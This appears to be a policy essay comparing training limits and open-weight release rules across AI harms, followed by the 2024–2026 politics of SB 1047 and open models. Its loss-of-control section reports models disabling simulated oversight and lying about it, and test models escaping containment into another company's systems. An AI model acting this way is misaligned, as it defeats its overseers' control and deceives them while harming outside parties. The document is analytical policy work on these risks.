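The models have also improved since. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one core task, which was to choose the right pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong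 ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method and so could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

If good advice had given all 60 people who requested materials the same success rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who avoided the models' mistakes were probably also better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

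Test scores also suggest that novices were not getting the full benefit of the models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports results from a test on fixing failed virology experiments. Experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. Some of the gap between novices with AI and the models alone may come from comparing older models with newer ones, but some could close as people get better at using AI.

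The companies' safety classifiers were off during the trial, so participants got roughly the help an unguarded open model of the same ability would have given. The trial is decent evidence that publishing the weights of such a model in mid-2025 would have added little to what a novice could do. It is almost no evidence about the effect of publishing one in late 2026, and no comparable trial with newer models appears to be public.

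It also did not measure what AI does for experts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let skilled people test and refine far more designs than before. The agents can also help remove safeguards from specialised biological models, which predict or design things like proteins. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey that rated 23% of the best-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. A rule on frontier training would miss most of these tools because they are much smaller than frontier models. A release rule written only for large language models would also miss most of them.

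Even so, a release rule helps more against biological attack than against any other harm here. The developer of a closed model can filter requests and report suspicious accounts. A training rule is likely to delay a model for far less time than it takes to prepare defences such as vaccines. Other measures help whichever rule a government chooses. RAND recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, which can stop an attacker whichever model he used, as well as detecting misuse early and being able to trace an attack to its source.

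### Cyberattack, and whether openness favours defenders

An attacker might use AI to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it and then move through the victim's network. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers increasingly find attackers, some linked to states, using their models for this kind of work. Most of that evidence comes from companies monitoring their own closed services. People running open models on their own machines leave no such record, so the known cases can't show which kind of model does more damage.

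A training rule delays new hacking abilities for everyone. A release rule lets some defenders use those abilities before the public can, so they can fix software flaws first. The two sides disagree about whether defenders would be better off if everyone had the models.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July industry letter, argues for openness. It concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it says attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and respond to them. It adds that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

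The best example for this argument is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's models. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. A compressed version of the open-weight GLM-5.2 then helped the company work out how the break-in happened.

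This doesn't show that everyone needs such a model. Closed companies could vet defenders in advance, though a small organisation might not think to apply until after an attack. GLM-5.2 was also good enough despite being months behind the best closed models, so a release rule that held back only the most capable models would have left Hugging Face with a useful open one.

In the statement published by Anthropic, Amodei rejects the letter's assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, citing biology, where defences take years. The letter's argument is mainly about computer security, so it could be right about that while Amodei is right about biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may make this worse.

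The evidence on computer security is more mixed. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025. But Bengio and colleagues point out that defenders in critical industries struggle to adopt AI tools without standard ways to check their quality. Unlike a hospital, a criminal can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten.

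Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Testing can measure how well a model finds software flaws, but not whether hospitals will install the fixes before criminals use the same model. For hacking, a temporary restriction with early access for defenders makes more sense than a permanent ban on publication, which would eventually deprive smaller defenders of tools that determined attackers could get elsewhere.

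### Loss of control over AI systems

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires a system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability harmfully, and runs somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about whether all three conditions will ever hold. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they had done.

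The break-in at Hugging Face was much less serious than that, but AI systems did escape an environment meant to contain them and get into another company's computers. They were closed models that OpenAI was testing before public release, so no release rule would have applied. The relevant measures require secure testing, outside inspectors and limits on what a company does with its own unreleased models.

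The incident also weakens an argument in Jeremy Howard's 2023 fast.ai essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard wrote that a model cannot cause harm without being used, so developing one cannot be harmful, and governments should regulate use instead. But developers have to run a model to test it, and in the Hugging Face incident, testing affected an outside company before any customer had the model.

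Concordia AI and Z.AI go further and leave loss of control out of their framework's list of risks, saying there is no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it publishes open weights, but the claim fits the Hugging Face case.

However, a lack of evidence is less reassuring when few people can collect it. A company testing its own model can read the logs after something goes wrong, but nobody has logs from all the private copies of an open model. Openness also affects the third condition, because anyone can run a downloaded model with no precautions, or give it the sort of reckless instruction that researchers use in tests. The framework warns that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and that many products may inherit an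 open model's ability to get around monitoring.

Nobody seems to have a good plan for keeping open-weight AI under control. Most research on AI control assumes an operator who wants to control the AI and will make some sacrifices to do so. OpenAI fits that description, though imperfectly, but not everyone who downloads a model does.

If closed companies meet this danger first, we can't count on them to warn everyone, because they would have commercial reasons to keep quiet and may not agree on what counts as a serious warning sign.

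A better reply is that someone running an open model at home has far fewer chips than a large company, and that companies with stronger models under control could help contain a dangerous model. This is plausible as long as the strongest models are under control, which is another reason to start with the frontier companies. A training rule does more against loss of control because it can apply from the first day anyone runs the model. A release rule becomes important later, if a model that is dangerous without precautions is about to become available to people who won't take any.

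### What safety research gets from open weights

Open weights also help people trying to prevent loss of control. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that some of this work requires the weights, which a company's ordinary service doesn't provide. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims, repeat each other's experiments and attack a model with the tools criminals would use. Much of what is known about how easily safeguards can be removed comes from such attacks on open models.

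Microsoft suggests in its letter that openness may be one of the most important paths to safe AI. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious, saying that someone is more likely to find a model's flaws when more people study it, but that this isn't guaranteed. They add that attackers can use an open model to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones, and that the company would be more likely to notice if they tested the closed model directly.

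How much research a release rule would prevent depends on which models it covers. The experiments on modular training used small models, which a rule aimed at dangerous capabilities would hardly affect. Other researchers need stronger models. Those studying how a model recognises that it is being tested, for instance, need one that can do so. If a release rule kept all such models private, independent researchers would need secure access to them at the companies or at a government institute. Companies have so far given outside evaluators less access than they promised, so legislators should write that access into the rule.

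### A hostile state overtaking others

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will have the most powerful model. Chip controls would help prevent this to the extent that they work, whereas an American rule restricting the release of model weights would block no important step, because that government wouldn't need to publish anything.

Other training rules could make matters worse. If the rules slowed only American companies, a rival government that kept its own supply of chips could catch up, unless its laboratories relied heavily on American progress. An agreement with the rival would avoid this problem, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

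A hostile government could also steal a closed model. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Companies could make some improvements quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. A release rule depends on weights staying private until someone decides to publish them, while a training rule can require companies to start on security before they have a model worth stealing.

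The strongest open models now come mostly from Chinese companies, so an American release rule would keep little from the Chinese government. It could do more against poorer hostile governments, which may be able to run a downloaded model they could never have trained, but they could still download a Chinese model unless China had a similar rule.

Brookings argues that penalising open models at home would give other countries the lead in them. It compares this with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced innovation in the United States while Chinese makers expanded elsewhere. The warning about commercial influence is fair, but a country can lose customers for its open models without losing its military lead. People who worry about a hostile state should say whether they mean its commercial influence or its military power.

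### Power concentrated in a few firms

Rules meant to prevent other harms can cause this one. Howard's 2023 essay distinguishes holding a complete model from using it through a restricted service. He argues that no one can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so a rule that demands such a guarantee keeps the complete model from the public. The companies that hold it can use all its abilities, including to build the next model, while everyone else depends on what those companies choose to sell.

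If AI becomes extremely powerful, Howard expects this difference to become politically dangerous. Whoever controls the models through which people get their information can influence what they believe. Others will try to get the models through theft, bribery or blackmail. A licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology, and large companies would have strong reasons to try to capture the board. He thinks it is safer to give everyone access and rely on the many well-meaning people to counter the few who aren't.

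Much of this argument rests on history and is hard to test. But the June 2026 government order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models showed how suddenly users can lose access to a closed model. Nobody can switch off a model that people already have on their own machines. Brookings also worries that a market with only a few closed providers would let them shape regulation to keep out competitors.

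Howard's remedy of trusting the well-meaning majority works only if they can stop the others in time, which is doubtful for biological weapons. Open weights also don't make people equal, because the largest models need expensive hardware, and the leading companies have more chips and better unreleased models. They would have those advantages even if governments passed no rules.

A release rule makes this harm worse, because it takes away the strongest models that outsiders can control themselves. The loss is smaller if the rule blocks only models that fail a test. The effect of a training rule depends on its design. A licence that only a few companies could afford would protect them from competition. A required wait before a company uses its newest model for AI research would mainly affect the leading companies and slow the feedback loop that Howard fears.

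### Sexual deepfakes and other abuse with small models

Someone can download an image model, fine-tune it on a few photographs of a real person, and make fake sexual pictures of that person. Bengio and colleagues regard this harm as well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common it is. The models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Neither a rule on frontier training nor a release rule limited to highly capable models would cover them.

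Legislators could write a release rule just for image models. But people will keep using the many that are already public, so each new release adds little risk unless it makes the pictures much more convincing or easier to produce. Concordia AI and Z.AI say that users can strip out any labelling a developer builds into an open model. Requiring every image model to mark its output would therefore help mainly against people who don't try to remove the mark.

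It makes more sense to act against the people who make and share the pictures, and against the services that help them. Howard's advice to regulate use is strongest here, because the victim can be identified and the culprit often can be too. Websites that host models can also remove versions made for abuse, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual users.

### The harms compared

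In the table, training rules include chip controls and limits on internal use. The release rule requires a test of the model without its safeguards before anyone publishes the weights, and bars publication if the model is too dangerous. The last column covers the proposal to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

| Harm | Training rules | Release rule | One test for all capable models |
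|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Some help: they delay the first dangerous models but miss small biological tools | Most help: it keeps unmonitored expert help from attackers while defences are still years away | Similar help, and it also checks whether a closed model's filters work |
| Cyberattack | Some help: they delay new hacking abilities, but for defenders too | Useful for a limited time: defenders can fix flaws before the public gets the model | Useful: it can hold back the most dangerous models and leave weaker open ones for defenders |
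| Loss of control | Most help: they can cover testing and internal use, where the Hugging Face break-in began | Little help at first: it matters once people without precautions could run a dangerous model | Partial help: a test just before release comes too late for internal accidents |
| Hostile state overtaking others | Mixed: chip controls slow the rival, but limits on domestic companies alone help it catch up | Little help: the rival can train its own model in secret | Little help: the rival need not submit a secret military model |
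| Power concentrated in a few firms | Depends on design: licences protect large companies, while limits on internal use restrain them | Makes it worse: outsiders lose the strongest models they could control themselves | Smaller cost: open models that pass remain available |
| Sexual deepfakes and similar abuse | Almost no help: the models are far too small | Little help: similar models are already public | Almost no help: less capable models are exempt |

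## The political cost of fighting over open models

Much of the 2023 exchange was about political tactics. The commenter expected a campaign against open models to make enemies that AI safety advocates would not make if they sought limits on training instead. Mowshowitz thought those people were already enemies and would fight any restriction, whether or not it targeted open models. Events in California tested both predictions within a year.

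### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have regulated the training of models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train, whether or not the developer published the weights. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes the bill's requirement that, before training a model, a developer be able to shut it down completely. The developer would also have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care that the model would not cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, described most of this as having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

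The bill did not forbid publishing weights, but open-weight developers feared that its shutdown requirement would amount to a ban on releasing any model it covered, because a company cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. They also objected to being held responsible for what strangers did to their models.

Legislators amended the bill to meet some of these complaints. The final text limited the shutdown duty to models and copies that the developer still controlled. It also made anyone who spent $10 million or more modifying a covered model responsible for the result (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Below that amount, the original developer was still responsible. If a stranger spent a few hundred dollars removing a model's refusals and someone then used it in an attack, the developer might have had to show in court that it had taken reasonable care to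 prevent this. Open developers therefore still had a real complaint, though only about future models, because even Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model of that summer, was below the bill's threshold.

CFO Dive reported that advocacy groups and Hollywood supported the bill while the big technology companies criticised it. Meta opposed it, but so did Google and OpenAI, whose best models were closed. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, and Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress called for its defeat. Anthropic obtained some changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

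Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, and his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention open models. He asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation or on its actual risks. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

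Mowshowitz can cite much of this as confirmation. The bill applied to whoever was training big models, as the commenter had recommended, but advocates of openness and closed companies both fought it, as Mowshowitz had expected. The commenter could reply that the bill was not really neutral, since the duties on shutdown and modified copies fell hardest on companies that published weights.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and no exemption for open weights. It mainly requires disclosure and has no shutdown requirement. This suggests that SB 1047 failed more because it was strict than because of how it treated open weights, although the political climate had also changed by then.

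### Who turned the opponents into a movement

In July 2024, while legislators were still amending SB 1047, Ngo published an essay urging people who worked on AI safety to adopt more cooperative strategies. He thought safety advocates' hostility to open source had played a significant part in turning effective accelerationism (e/acc), a loose online movement for developing technology as fast as possible, from a collection of anonymous Twitter accounts into an organised political force. He suggested that this hostility was perhaps the largest single cause of the change. He warned that the result might be a Trump White House strongly opposed to AI regulation.

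A commenter on the essay thought it gave open source too much weight. The movement wanted rapid technological progress and supported openness as a means to it, so it would have clashed with safety advocates over any proposal that slowed progress. If nobody had attacked open source or written SB 1047, the opponents would have rallied against some other bill.

Ngo answered that disagreeing in principle is very different from organising. Silicon Valley had disagreed with the Democrats for years before anyone there organised against them. He added that enthusiasm for innovation could have gone into other causes, citing a presidential candidate who campaigned against regulation without strong views on AI.

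Neither Ngo nor the commenter had much evidence. Ngo offered two examples, and neither fits his claim about open source very well. One was a flag bearing a dare to the government to come and take people's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. The other was a group of libertarians drawn towards the movement by opposition to SB 1047. Both look more like reactions to limits on computing and training, which he wanted advocates to concentrate on. When the commenter asked for more examples, Ngo said that nothing he could easily show came to mind and that he relied on impressions from knowing people in both camps. The commenter's reply relied on a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

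Ngo's practical advice, which doesn't depend on settling this, was to design proposals that leave perhaps a fifth of the problem unsolved, because covering the last part provokes disproportionate resistance. He thought anyone who expected the danger to come from large companies or governments should basically ignore open source. He predicted widespread support for regulating the leading laboratories within a few years, unless advocates turned their proposals into a referendum on openness. Another reader asked why he wrote as if open source meant small groups of hackers, when Meta was its largest supplier and had a model that rivalled the best.

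Some people in the field later accepted part of his criticism. One wrote that AI safety advocates had caused needless polarisation by not taking seriously the fear of concentrated power that motivates much of the support for openness. Another replied that the main disagreement with reasonable supporters of open source was over whether powerful AI would help attackers much more than defenders in biology.

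### The summer of 2026

By 2026 open models had much more powerful supporters than e/acc. In April, Andreessen Horowitz's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) argued that open tools would probably become the cornerstone of AI development by start-ups and researchers. Customers had also moved to open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of the text in late 2024. By April 2026, models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of it in a week. Restricting open models would have affected mostly hobbyists in 2023, but would now raise costs for many American businesses.

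That summer OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning officials about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Amodei stressed that developers lose control of a model after publishing it. OpenAI focused more on distillation and asked for a national framework for evaluating new models, though it did not explain how openness would fit into one. Its spokesperson also said that advances in Chinese open models were not an argument against openness.

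Some officials wanted to go further. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency regarded Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models. These remarks came amid reports that Washington might ban or sanction Chinese models.

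The talk of restrictions alarmed researchers as well as businesses. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a big problem for research. People like him are potential allies for AI safety advocates, who seem to gain little by frightening them with a ban that would not stop a determined attacker.

The industry letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" appeared on 24 July, initially backed by about two dozen companies and groups. Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted it on X. The later copy published by Microsoft has well over 200 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Hugging Face. Companies that mainly use AI, such as DoorDash and Spotify, also signed.

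Besides its argument about security, the letter says that open weights let customers avoid depending on one supplier and keep control of their data. It asks the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. It also defends distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models. That qualification probably made it easier for OpenAI to sign.

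Mowshowitz assumed in 2023 that a limit on open models alone would be easier to pass because the powerful closed companies would not resist it. In 2026, two of the three companies he had in mind publicly opposed premature limits on open models. Both also publish some open models themselves, and signing a letter takes little effort, so they may still welcome a milder rule. But a legislator looking for industry support for a release rule would have found very little.

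The commenter had worried that safety advocates would seem to be bullying small communities. By 2026 that danger had largely passed, because the opponents of release rules included Nvidia and Google. But advocates of the rules now had to contend with several of the richest companies in the world.

### Anthropic alone

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Amodei responded that the company had never called for a ban on open models, but the criticism continued.

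Anthropic's isolation had causes besides the fight over open weights. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in February after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had disagreed with the White House about how serious the vulnerability behind the June export order was. Anthropic seems to have lost little commercially. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and Axios found that business customers were still paying its high prices.

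People who disagreed about open weights could evidently still cooperate on frontier training. Employees of rival laboratories signed the petition on pacing within days of the letter, and OpenAI later matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. This cooperation fits the commenter's advice better than Mowshowitz's expectation of a single group opposed to everything.

### Who profits from each position

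Almost everyone prominent in the dispute would make or lose money from its outcome.

| Participant | Commercial interest | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so more models in more places mean more buyers | Led the July letter |
| Cloud and hosting companies, such as Amazon and Together AI | Can charge for running open models that they did not pay to train | Signed |
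| Venture investors, such as Andreessen Horowitz | Their start-ups can build on cheap models | Signed |
| OpenAI and Google | Sell closed models and lose business to cheaper open ones, but also publish some open models | Signed, though OpenAI also warned of risks |
| Anthropic | Sells closed models at high prices | Did not sign, and wants mandatory testing |
| Chinese laboratories | Gain foreign users without needing enough chips to serve them all | Publish most of their leading models |

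The table gives a reason to check everyone's arguments, but it doesn't show which are right. Nvidia would profit from open models, and Anthropic from a ban on them, whether or not the models were dangerous. Some companies have interests on both sides. Amazon and Google, for instance, signed the letter even though they are large investors in Anthropic.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules written for their own benefit. Opponents of licensing alleged it in 2023, and David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly his AI czar, repeatedly accused Anthropic of it in 2026. He says the company uses fear of AI to get rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models.

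Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, describes how the argument grew in August. The investor Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management had signed the July letter, claimed on a podcast that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. Sacks added that a new agency would create long queues of models waiting for approval, while China accepted no such limits. He wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks considers it "too powerful to centralize".

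Amodei answered that his company tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but thought open models only partly solve this because people still need a lot of computing power to train and run them. Kahn mostly sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they are subject to plenty of regulations.

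The restaurant comparison works for small companies, which are mostly exempt from the frontier laws, but it works less well for a capable open model. A start-up with little revenue can publish a model that takes customers from Anthropic, and a release rule would apply to that model because of its capabilities, whatever the company's size. If the model failed the rule's test and Anthropic's closed model passed, Anthropic would gain a great deal. The rule might still be right, but somebody other than the closed companies should design and run the test.

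Anthropic has supported rules that would apply to itself, which counts against the charge that it only wants to burden its competitors. Axios reports that the company endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports on the results, and penalties for companies that didn't comply. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

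### A bill to promote open models

Congress has gone further in promoting open models than in restricting them. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, on 27 August. According to its full title, the bill would have the Secretary of Commerce "support the adoption and use of American open artificial intelligence models" (Policy Soup, *H.R. 10152 (119th)*, 2026). A House subcommittee took it up five days later along with eleven other bills (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*, 2026).

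The subcommittee approved it the same day. According to Evans' office in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the Commerce Department would look for obstacles to using American open models and work with companies to remove them. It would also publish assessments of leading models from adversary countries, covering censorship, poor security, weak safeguards, and risks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Only models that Americans develop and make available would qualify for support.

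The bill would not stop anyone from publishing or using a model. It would have the government look for weapons risks in Chinese open models, while the supporting half of the bill seems to rest on the assumption that American ones are worth spreading. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, complained of double standards. It was right on this narrow point, because a dangerous capability is equally dangerous in a Chinese or an American model.

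Evans' bill still needed approval from the full committee, while eleven other AI bills had already cleared that stage. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to meet transparency rules, report incidents and undergo outside audits. Unless Congress passes Evans' bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

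### Whether incidents changed minds

The commenter had expected clear cases of misuse to reduce enthusiasm for openness. By the summer of 2026 it was public knowledge that safeguards were easy to strip from open models, yet the July letter still drew over 200 signatories.

The year's most alarming incident, the Hugging Face break-in, involved closed models. Days after OpenAI disclosed its part in it, two House members, one from each party, announced the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. The companies would have to build the means to obey. The letter defending open weights came out the day after the bill was announced, and supporters of openness soon had a new argument,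 because Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to investigate the attack.

This doesn't refute the commenter, who predicted a reaction to people being hurt, because no attack with many victims has been publicly traced to an open-weight model. But Mowshowitz warned that supporters would treat each release without a catastrophe as evidence of safety, and that describes the mood of 2026 fairly well.

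He was too pessimistic about what supporters would concede. The July letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and the Manhattan Institute, which wants many more open releases, would put each model through an independent risk evaluation first. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) also grants that open models pose unusual safety problems, but argues that the United States should build safer ones because developers will otherwise use Chinese models. These supporters oppose bans, but several of them could probably accept a risk evaluation before release.

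### Whether limits on training met less resistance

Limits on training in China were easier to support than any limit at home. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Nvidia had long resisted such rules, but the Megaspeed scandal weakened its position. Its chief executive, Huang, resigned but returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board, which added to the pressure for controls.

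This support comes more from rivalry with China than from worry about AI. The same rivalry hurts proposals to limit American companies, because opponents can say that China would take the lead.

Binding rules for American developers met strong resistance throughout 2026. The draft Great American AI Act would have set rules for catastrophic risks and barred states for three years from regulating model development. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported in June that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. The Cato Institute noted that the draft had significant protections for open source, so protecting open models did not win over the rest of the industry. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*,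 2026). The same month, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax".

But even Republicans were not uniformly opposed. Republican-governed Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, which would limit training more strictly than anything in SB 53.

The November elections showed how much public interest in AI had grown. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and a Michigan candidate who called for a pause in AI development won a seat in the House. Many voters were presumably thinking more of electricity bills, noise and water than of catastrophe. But limits on building data centres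 restrict large-scale training whatever the motive, and ordinary voters have no comparable reason to care about published weights.

Ngo predicted this appetite for regulation in 2024, and it survived the quarrels over SB 1047 and open weights. Congress is also focusing on the companies he expected. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI, but her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

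Getting any of this into law will be hard. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 House members. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans there. Overriding a presidential veto with every member voting would take 67 senators and 290 House members, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Trump's administration has opposed binding safety mandates, so a limit on training would probably need a veto-proof majority.

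Rules for frontier companies could attract a broader coalition than limits on open models. That doesn't mean a strict cap on training would pass, since it has hardly any organised support in Congress. Most of the proposals for frontier companies would instead require reports, audits or the ability to stop a model in an emergency. The kill switch bill, which has sponsors from both parties, revives SB 1047's shutdown duty. This would again be a problem for any covered company that had published its weights, because it couldn't shut down copies that others had downloaded.

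### Trading open releases for cooperation

The leading laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a compromise in which any company that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

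The think tank complains that American companies publish open models when it suits them, so developers cannot plan around future releases. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models had permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones.

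It also argues that Americans would be safer using American models. In a 2025 government test using common tricks for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be taken over by an attacker. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write badly flawed code when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. None of this proves deliberate sabotage, and the Manhattan Institute says there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state.

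For the bargain to work, a published model must be good enough to take users from the Chinese alternatives, but a model more capable than anything people can already download adds to the risk almost by definition. The Manhattan Institute concedes that the range of models that are both competitive and safe to publish may be narrow. It would be wider if companies competed on security and reliability as well as ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss suggests this is possible, since it resisted takeover by attackers at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the government's test.

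A fixed schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators. If a company had promised a release in March and the February test results were unclear, the company would risk losing its antitrust protection by waiting. Congress could avoid this by letting companies postpone a release without penalty when an evaluation is failed or unfinished.

The antitrust protection is the attraction for people who want to slow frontier training, since a joint slowdown is legally risky without it. The proposed safe harbour is for cooperation on safety and against theft, so Congress would have to say explicitly that it also covered a slowdown. Mowshowitz had called a requirement to open up the only limit on closed companies that supporters of openness would back, but they might accept protection for a slowdown too if they got regular releases in return.

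### Other countries' independence

A fight over American open models also affects foreign governments that have no say in it. Kahn, citing the Financial Times, reports that Britain began assessing how much losing access to leading AI systems would harm it after the June export order interrupted foreign access to Anthropic's models. Britain has also announced a £500 million fund for its own AI industry. President Macron of France had drawn a similar lesson.

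If Washington restricted open releases, countries that rely on American open models could depend on American companies whose services Washington might cut off at any time, use Chinese open models, or pay for expensive alternatives of their own. Many would probably choose a Chinese model for at least some purposes, which would make them less willing to help enforce an American release rule.

A limit on frontier training would leave existing models available and would be easier for these governments to accept. Chip controls could meet more opposition. Brazil and Indonesia, which the November rule covers, may reasonably ask why their AI industries should wait for permission from the US government.
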